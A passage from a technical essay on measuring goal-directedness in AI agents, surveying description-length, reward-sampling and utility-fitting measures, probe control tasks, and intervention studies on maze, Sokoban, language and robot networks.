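| moves at random for 100 steps | 200 | 204 | 208 |

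Running in circles is clearly the behaviour of a device. The detour to the blue balloon favours the agent description by almost 17 bits, or about 100,000 to 1, because even a clumsy route there is hard to explain as a reaction to nearby cells. In another run, the object went straight to the magenta balloon, which favoured the agent description by 10 bits.

The random walk shows a weakness of relying on the ratio alone. The calculation gives a 92% probability that the object is a device, but both descriptions are longer than the plain record. By Dennett's standard there is no pattern, even though one description is slightly less bad than the other.

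In another run, the path changed direction midway, from the magenta balloon to the green one. If the agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent description takes 133 bits and the device description is shorter, at 93. If the agent can change goals, its description takes 44 bits, far fewer than the device's. Allowing changes could be a problem, because on a grid with a target in every cell, an agent that changed its target at every step could reproduce any walk. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by making changes improbable. At step 50, switching to one of four goals takes nearly 8 bits, while naming the next move takes 2.

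In these experiments, no goal can encode a policy because only four goals exist. The general version of the theory allows every computable reward function and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), so a reward that lists an action for every cell has a lower weight because its length includes the whole list. Devices get weights in the same way. But some device programs contain a planner and a goal, so an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of the planner.

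A speed prior, which also penalises devices for their running time, removes that limit. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for planning time, so if a reward can encode any device, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving goals a weight of 2^(−2 × length), which counts each bit twice. On the grid, a target cell would then count as 9 bits instead of 4.6, and a policy table written as a reward would count as 116 instead of 58. This would usually prevent the relabelling, but the factor of two is an ad hoc fix.

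The choice of devices matters just as much. The devices in the maze have no information about their location, so none of them can store a route for each cell. A network that looked up its route to the magenta balloon in a policy table would therefore count as an agent. The experiments distinguish simple reflexes from behaviour that leads to a distant place, but they don't test whether anything planned the route.

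### Sampling rewards and sampling policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy at random. One picks an action for each state, with every policy equally likely. The other picks a random reward function and then finds a policy that is best, or nearly best, for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

G(π) = P(π from sampled rewards) / P(π from sampled policies).

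With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies. A policy that is best for one in every 1,000 reward functions would have a G of about 1,000, which saves 10 bits.

Every policy is best for some reward function, but G depends on how many reward functions lead to it. Suppose the planner looks only at the immediate reward, like the greedy planner in the degenerate pairs, and the reward for each action in each state is an independent random number. Each action is then equally likely to be the best one, so every policy is equally common and G is always 1. Rewards that merely encode a policy therefore do not raise its score. G can exceed 1 only if the structure of the environment makes some policies good for many rewards, for example because they lead to places with many options.

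Xu and Rivera also want to favour simple rewards, so they propose a version that gives random rewards to only some of the transitions between states and almost none to the rest. A reward that encodes a policy needs an entry for every state, which this sampling seldom produces if it leaves most transitions empty. But the restriction was weak in their small environments, because they drew the number of rewarded transitions uniformly from one to all of them, so on average about half had a reward.

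Nobody can go through all reward functions, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to guess whether a policy came from a reward function or was random. If the two sources are equally common and the classifier gives a probability c that the policy came from a reward function, then G = c / (1 − c). They generated 10,000 small environments, solved half of them for a random reward and gave the rest random policies. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put in a state. Policies from reward functions stayed put less often and passed through states with more exits.

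In less structured environments, where each action could lead almost anywhere, the best policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread so evenly that the most common one appeared at most three times. This is probably because all actions then have similar long-term prospects, so the best action depends mostly on the immediate reward. Making the rewards sparser didn't make the spread less even. However, with a million policies, as in the ten-state environments, even one 100 times more common than average would appear only about once in 10,000 samples, so this test could easily miss moderate differences in how common the policies are.

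Xu and Rivera also tried their method on Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. They spoiled trained policies by changing 70 to 80 of the 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers rated the spoiled policies about as goal-directed as the originals. When they replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi where it was, the rating went up. The classifiers had apparently learned to rely on how often a policy stays still. That would be a poor guide on the 5 by 5 grid, where an agent stays still once it has reached its target but not if it paces back and forth forever.

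Their experiment with a language model is further from the definition. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on maths problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and others from a single random token in each text, a rough equivalent of sparse reward. A classifier given the copies' activations could still tell the two kinds apart, with some noise, when the copies were trained on problems from another collection. This shows that the training signal leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, but not that the copies with sparse signals pursued goals.

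### Predicting actions from a utility function

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A utility function U gives a number to each outcome. For each level of success at U, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. In the environments they study, these policies have the form

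π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) measures how good action a is for U in state s, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses good actions. If β is zero, it acts at random. The score of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)) ],

where n is the number of actions, the sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that π produces. This is the number of bits (or nats, with natural logarithms) that the goal saves compared with a record that treats every action as equally likely.

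A mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction that gives each direction 50% gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

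Multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged. The number can be negative because β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that putting a minus sign on the score of policies that do worse than chance would separate the two mice. But this fixes the sign only for a utility function someone has already chosen, so it can't rule out the reversed degenerate pair.

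They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they knew the utility function, they used it directly. When they treated it as unknown, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and scored an optimal policy each time, in nats:

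| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the utility function is known, the score mostly falls as the task gets easier, because success becomes weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for anything. The score stays high when the utility function is unknown, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true one does. For a single goal square, the search found a slightly worse utility function than the true one. This can happen because the search can get stuck, so it gives only a lower limit on the score.

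Mistakes reduced the scores a great deal. When the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, it scored 2.4 with the known utility function and 26.1 with the unknown one. When it acted at random half the time, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The drop for the known utility is surprisingly steep, possibly because the measure is based on agents that avoid serious mistakes more than minor ones, and an agent acting at random near a cliff doesn't do this.

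Allowing rewards that encode the policy would make this measure useless. In the earlier walk to (3, 5), describing the agent's actions takes about 16 bits if every action is treated as equally likely. If the utility function rewards being on (3, 5), the agent's route is one of 15 equally short ones, so the goal leaves about 4 bits unexplained and saves 12. If the utility function instead rewards each action that the policy takes, it saves all 16, so the relabelled policy scores higher than the target. MacDermott and colleagues use the best-scoring utility function and, unlike Orseau and colleagues, add no penalty for specifying it.

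They acknowledge that every deterministic policy scores the maximum if the utility function can depend on the agent's actions. They therefore let it depend only on other things, such as which cell the agent is on. This excludes many policies. Suppose an agent moves up from (2, 2) to (2, 3), and down from (3, 3) to (3, 2). It could instead have moved right from (2, 2) to (3, 2), and left from (3, 3) to (2, 3). If there is no deadline, no reward that depends only on the cell makes both of the agent's moves strictly best, because (2, 3) would have to be better than (3, 2) for the first move and worse for the second.

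But the restriction works only if the permitted variables don't reveal the agent's actions. If a square's description included the agent's last move, the utility function could encode the whole policy again. For an agent that follows instructions, MacDermott and colleagues recommend letting the utility function depend on the instruction too, which is reasonable but adds a separate set of rewards for each instruction. They mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative, and using both seems sensible.

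Even with sensible restrictions, a high score doesn't identify the goal. In CliffWorld, the agent was optimal for four squares but seemed to want only the nearest ones. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a similar problem by asking how we could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It concludes that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Dennett would accept some of this. Two observers could use different patterns, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and both could make money betting on what happens next. But their success would depend on patterns that are really in the data, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary.

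### Performance compared with capability

A clumsy agent that tries hard and a skilful one that doesn't bother can score equally low on all of these measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the model's abilities − random performance).

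In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model estimates one block's height. They then simulate a builder that estimates equally well and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers averaged 17 cm and the model's towers averaged 16.5 cm, the model would score 0.75.

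They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the spring of 2025, all now long out of date. None was clearly fully goal-directed in the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and moved on. Encouragement in the instructions helped one model but didn't close the gap.

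A reward that encodes the policy isn't a problem here, because the researchers choose the goal instead of searching for one that fits. However, the score covers only the goal in the instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a model had to reach a goal square in a grid that also contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. A score for reaching the square would count these moves as ordinary errors, although they suggest that something else was attracting the model.

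The score also doesn't show what form the goal takes inside the model. Two models that perform equally well on the whole task and on its parts get the same score, even if one compares possible towers and the other follows memorised habits.

### Same behaviour, same score

Like Kosoy's measure, the measures defined on policies or recorded actions cannot distinguish two networks that always act alike. The walk to (3, 5) saves 11.6 bits whether the network worked out the route or looked it up in one of 25 stored tables. The classifier for LLaMA-2 is an exception because it uses the model's activations, but it detects the kind of training the model had.

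The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without any search. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is far shorter. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to treat the network as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board.

Dennett defends a similar view against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett made a second set of pictures by scattering black dots most densely around five centres, then repeatedly picking a narrow strip and giving all its dots the majority colour. The process has no rule for making sharp-edged bars, but the result looks much like the original bars. Close inspection can reveal the difference, but Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore it and describe both sets as bars.

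Ignoring the process is sensible for someone who only wants to predict more pictures of the same kind, but the process matters to anyone who plans to add a wall or retrain the network. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their score covers only the situations in which they observed the policy, so two systems can get identical scores if their policies differ only in other situations.

They hope to apply their measure to a network's internals by letting the utility function depend on hidden activations. This could distinguish networks that behave identically, but it could also remove the measure's main safeguard. Some activations determine the network's next action, so a utility function that depends on them could reward the network for whatever it was about to do.

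## Testing goal variables in trained networks

Any tool that learns from a network's activations may compute things that the network itself doesn't. Language researchers met this problem years before the dispute over alignment maps, when they trained probes. A probe is a small model that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from another network's activations. The debate over probes produced a control task that mostly rewards memorising and a way to measure in bits how much a model had to learn, both of which a test for goal variables needs.

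### What a probe learns by itself

A probe may predict parts of speech accurately because the network represents them, or only because the probe itself has learned to recognise them. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from the usual 45 part-of-speech tags. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

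Here are three of their results for the language model ELMo, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. The random tags closely resemble a policy table because each word has one arbitrary entry.

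Other researchers soon criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its control tag never changes. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, so the control task is a poor match for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74% of the random tags right, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain anything useful for a random task.

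Researchers still use control tasks, and now sometimes design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state will succeed. Transplants from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by learning only where each state came from. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

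### Measuring length by learning speed

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) evaluated probes by counting bits instead of measuring accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for a long text, but only Alice has the tags, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She could train a probe to predict the tags, then send Bob the probe and corrections for its errors, but a large probe would take many bits to send.

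Prequential coding avoids sending the probe at all. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a learning algorithm, including its random seed. Alice sends a small first block of tags in a plain code. Both of them train the same probe on this block, so they get the same predictions, and Alice uses these to shorten the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

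where xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its tag, and pᵢ is a model trained only on earlier examples. If the tags follow a simple rule, the probe learns it early and the remaining tags take few bits. If they follow no rule, the probe pays for nearly every new word.

The difference was clearest in ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context. There the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which is the wrong order. But the random tags took about 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones 173,000. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks better than accuracy did, which is useful because flexible alignment maps easily fit untrained networks.

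The same code works for actions on the 5 by 5 grid. A learner that only memorises has to guess blindly among the five actions for all 625 combinations of target and cell in every layout. Each guess takes 2.32 bits, so the total for 100 layouts is about 145,000 bits, the same as for the policy tables.

Suppose another learner works out how to find routes after 400 examples and from then on gives the right action a probability of 99%. Encoding the first 400 actions takes 929 bits, and each later action takes 0.0145 bits, for a total of about 1,830 bits over 100 layouts. A real learner would improve gradually, but the totals would differ in the same way.

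This also gives an estimate of the learned rule's length. If the learner had known the rule from the start, encoding all 62,500 actions would have taken about 906 bits. The remaining 923 bits were needed because it had to learn the rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that this excess is the area between the curve of the learner's error over time and the curve's final level. An exact calculation would require retraining the model after every example, so in practice researchers retrain after each block of examples.

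Prequential codes for neural networks can be very short. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), one such code stored the labels for a standard collection of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length of a plain list. But *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm, so a slow learner can make a simple rule look long. Finzi and colleagues consider the method a useful but crude starting point, particularly when someone has already recorded a training run's errors.

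### A procedure for goal variables

The following procedure combines the swap test, the limits on size and the methods for checking probes into one test for goal variables. No published work seems to have done this.

1. **Locate the variable and run swaps.** Use a linear alignment map, new inputs, and pairs of runs for which the action should change. Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network.
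2. **Measure the variable's capacity.** Round its activations more and more coarsely, or add noise, until the swaps begin to fail. The number of values that still have different effects gives the capacity in bits.
3. **Fit two models to what happens downstream.** Use swaps to record the network's action for many combinations of goal value and situation. One model is a single planner that takes both as inputs. The other has a free table for each goal value in each layout. As a control, give every goal value a random policy and fit the planner to those. If it fits them about as briefly, it is flexible enough to be a table itself.
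4. **Compare code lengths while adding goals and layouts.** Both models must cover the same cases.
5. **Write in unused goal values.** Choose values that never occurred in training, and check whether the agent reaches the new target as well as whether its moves look right.

A network that plans and a network that stores its policies should differ in only some of these measurements:

| Measurement | Target cell and shared planner | Policy index and stored tables |
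|---|---|---|
| swaps | succeed | succeed |
| capacity on the grid | 4.6 bits | 4.6 bits |
| extra bits for another target | almost none | as many as for the first |
| new layouts | correct actions, no extra bits | mistakes, or more stored entries |
| unused goal values | agent reaches the new target | agent repeats a familiar policy or fails |

Fitting models to a network's actions measures how briefly someone can describe those actions, not how the network produces them. The comparison could therefore favour a planner even if the network doesn't contain one.

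One remedy is to test more fresh layouts than the network could store tables for. Another is to use the network itself as the learner in the prequential code. Researchers would teach it an additional target in a few layouts and add up its errors as it learns. A network with a shared planner only has to connect the new instruction to the right goal value, so the errors should soon disappear, even in layouts where it wasn't taught the new target, whereas a network with tables has to learn new entries for each layout. Learning speed also depends on factors such as the size of each training update, so the experiment needs a control, such as teaching an identical copy a random policy.

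None of the studies below completes all five steps, but most include a version of the first, and some come close to completing the last.

### One piece of cheese

Mini and colleagues studied a maze network with 3.5 million parameters. Swapping its eleven cheese-tracking channels gave mixed results, but the researchers' manual edits come close to the fifth step. The cheese was only ever near the top-right corner during training, so an activation that marks another part of the maze is a goal value that the network never had to use.

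The researchers removed the cheese, set one activation in one channel to +5.5, and calculated how likely the network was to go straight to the matching square. Their score is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path, which makes short and long paths comparable. On 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all the squares. Editing all eleven channels raised it to 0.695. These edits gave only partial control, since at a probability of 0.65 per move, the network would make ten correct moves in a row only about 1% of the time.

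The network's ordinary behaviour is stronger evidence against stored routes. In 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside the training region and the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. The researchers drew these from a million possible mazes, and training had used only 100,000, so the network can't have seen many of them. A policy index with one entry for each training location would have had no entry for any of these cheese positions.

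Other results are as consistent with a small policy index as with a goal. The team recorded how the activations changed when they removed the cheese from a maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it often made the network ignore the cheese, while adding it had no effect on how often the network went to the cheese. A similar vector made the network more likely to go to the top-right corner. These vectors could be adjusting two goals, or strengthening and weakening two policies, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner".

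The network may also rely on something simpler than planning. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the network would go there, even after the team controlled for walking distance. A planner that only counted steps would not use the straight-line distance.

Mini and colleagues did not measure the channels' capacity or compare code lengths. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid, so a single marked position could carry up to 8 bits. They mapped which squares were easier to steer towards, but did not count how many positions have distinct effects on the route.

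### Three keys and a gem

A later study used mazes with several targets. In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The network had five convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small grid of weights at every position), while the cheese network had fifteen.

The network had no separate channels for the four objects. When the researchers put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded, but with different average strengths. In one layer, the response strengths along the route had an average correlation of 0.956 between objects.

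This suggested that changing the overall strength of the activations might change the target. The researchers built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. With its activations unchanged, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of runs. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it took the green key first in 94% of runs. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first in 52%. The agent could still navigate, although at extreme settings it more often collected nothing.

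The navigation is evidence for a shared mechanism because the objects changed places between runs, so a single number couldn't have selected a fixed route such as "take the left arm". It selected an object, and the rest of the network steered the agent to it.

But the number behaves like an arbitrary index. A negative offset led to the red key in the last convolutional layer, while a positive one did in an earlier layer, and the researchers couldn't predict which offset would produce which target. With only four objects, the choice takes 2 bits, and the network could have a separate routine for approaching each one. The most helpful test here would be to try a target that the network had never pursued, but nobody did this.

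The layer doesn't cleanly separate the goal from the situation either. Activations were strongly negative in the areas that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Adding a constant may therefore have imitated a later stage of the game instead of setting a goal. When the researchers set the activations in three arms to zero, the agent always went to the fourth arm. It still avoided the zeroed arms after they shuffled the objects. So these activations at least partly encode where the agent should go rather than which objects it should collect.

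### Plans for pushing boxes

The best evidence that a trained network plans comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Several teams have studied one type of network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a Sokoban agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The smallest probes saw only the activations for that one square and had 160 parameters. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board. The probes on activations did far better, so they weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves. The predicted directions formed connected paths that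 grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a path that turned out to be blocked. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found that the stored plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead, and that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

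*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how the weights produce these plans. A high activation in a "right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each path one square at a time, and other kernels let it turn a corner. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the path until it disappears. If two paths compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

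These kernels are the kind of shared mechanism that the code-length comparison is meant to detect. The weights connecting one 32-channel state to another take 9 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 numbers, however many levels the network plays and however large they are. The network was trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but after the researchers made the path-extending kernels 1.4 times stronger, it solved a 40 by 40 level, which a table of stored solutions couldn't do. However, the sharing is partly built in, because convolutional networks, including both maze networks, have to use the same weights at every square whether or not they plan.

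The path channels also show how swap tests can mislead. They list the direction for each square along the route, so they are a small policy table that the network rewrites for every level. The targets have separate channels, and the planner makes the path from those. Editing the box channels produced a chosen alternative action in 86% of cases, and someone who looked only at this figure might call the path channels a goal variable.

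A better test of the goal would be to move a target in the target channels alone and see whether the kernels build a new path to it. The intervention scores cover the channels for paths and next actions, but not those for targets. Even a successful test would miss the network's preference for short routes, which isn't stored in any goal variable. The network takes shorter paths because they connect to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

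### Goals given in words

Sen Sharma and colleagues gave a language model its goals as a written list of programming tasks. In their most impressive swap, they used two lists that began with the same tasks but differed in the next one. When they made 250 of the model's attention heads read the stored activations for the other list, the model wrote that list's next task in about 94% of cases, even in another programming language.

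The same activations can produce code in different languages, which is some evidence that they encode a goal, since a stored sequence of words couldn't do this. But the swap takes place very close to the instruction, so its success is weak evidence about what the model does afterwards. An index that picks out a stored routine, such as one for detecting palindromes, would also pass this test if the routine could be written in either language.

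The variable is also less localized than the swap test assumes. When the researchers blocked their original 122 heads from reading the task, the model still did most tasks correctly because the information got through by other routes. Blocking 250 heads sharply reduced its accuracy. The model also seems to reread the list and compare it with the code so far, rather than carry the goal forward from word to word. To test this, the researchers transplanted the part of the heads' activity that determines what they look for, taking it from a run that had completed more tasks. The model then skipped ahead to the expected task in about 57% of cases, compared with 3% with random heads.

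Sen Sharma and colleagues don't report how many bits the encoding can hold or how the code length grows with the number of tasks. A useful further experiment would combine parts of two encodings, such as "count" from one task and "palindromes" from another, to request an operation that neither run performed.

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They used a version trained on ten tasks in one simulated kitchen scene. Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's activations at layer 8 made the robot do a different task in 12 of 18 runs. From layer 12 to layer 20, adding fixed vectors or replacing activations only once failed in all 158 runs. The goal had spread by those layers, and redirecting the robot reliably required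 replacing activations at every step of producing an action.

The robot's mistakes look like those of a policy index. In 24 runs, the instruction combined familiar objects and places in a new way, and in five the robot carried out a similar task from training. For instance, when told to put the cream cheese on the stove, it put the bowl there. It also ignored the word "not". When told not to do a task, it did the task in 79% of runs, about as often as it completed a task it had been told to do. Training had included no prohibitions, so the instruction may have selected the nearest of ten learned behaviours.

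These results don't prove that the robot lacks a planner. It might have misread a new instruction and then planned competently for the wrong goal. Writing a vector for "cream cheese" and "stove" directly into layer 8 would help separate the two explanations, although a failure could still mean that the vector was badly made.

### Measuring a planner in the weights

All of these studies measure activations or actions, while a planner's length depends on the weights. One line of research tries to split a network's weights into separate mechanisms, using description length as a guide. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the whole list of weights θ as a sum of components,

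θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and train the components to meet three requirements. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. A component is simple if its matrices have low rank, which means that they act on few directions in the network's activations. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, with small errors.

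*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a different way to pursue the same three properties, making it practical to decompose larger networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the product of two lists of numbers, so a piece of a 500 by 500 weight matrix takes 1,000 numbers to specify instead of 250,000.

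They also made the test for unused pieces much harder. Removing a piece that isn't needed for some input should leave the output unchanged, whether it is removed alone or with any other unneeded pieces. Their method searches for the removals that change the output most and trains the decomposition to keep the output the same under them. This is a stronger requirement than a successful swap, because a description that gives the right outputs can still fail it. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

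Decomposing an agent's weights could, in principle, supply the measurement missing from the maze and language studies. Researchers would find the pieces that matter between the goal variable and the action, then count how many different pieces the agent needs as they add targets and layouts. The count should level off if the agent uses a shared planner, because every new case uses the same pieces. If the agent uses stored tables instead, the count should keep rising until the network can store no more.

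These methods are designed to reduce the length of the pieces used for each input, but what matters is the total across all cases. A table does very well on the per-input measure because looking up an action takes one entry, however long the table is, while a planner may need most of its parts for every move. A researcher who reported only the average number of pieces per input could therefore conclude that the table was the simpler mechanism.

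The absolute numbers would also be hard to interpret. At 8 bits per number, one piece of a 500 by 500 matrix takes 8,000 bits, more than the 2,000 bits assumed for a route-finding planner on the grid. A network's planner may be less compact than one a programmer would write, so how the total grows is probably more informative than how large it is. The count also depends on how the method divides the weights. If it split one planning mechanism into a separate piece for each target, the planner would look like a set of tables.

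The computation required may be less of an obstacle than it was. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version that takes much less computation because it finds only the mechanisms used on a chosen set of inputs. For a planner, those inputs could be the same situations paired with many different goals. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that the field should explicitly aim to shorten explanations, but leaves automating this to future work, partly because automation requires efficient measures of complexity.

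A sensible first trial would use two small networks on the 5 by 5 grid, one built to look up its routes in tables and the other to search for them. They would act identically on the layouts the tables cover, so their behaviour there couldn't show which network was which. If the count of pieces rose for the first network and levelled off for the second, researchers would have some reason to trust the count on a network whose workings they don't know.
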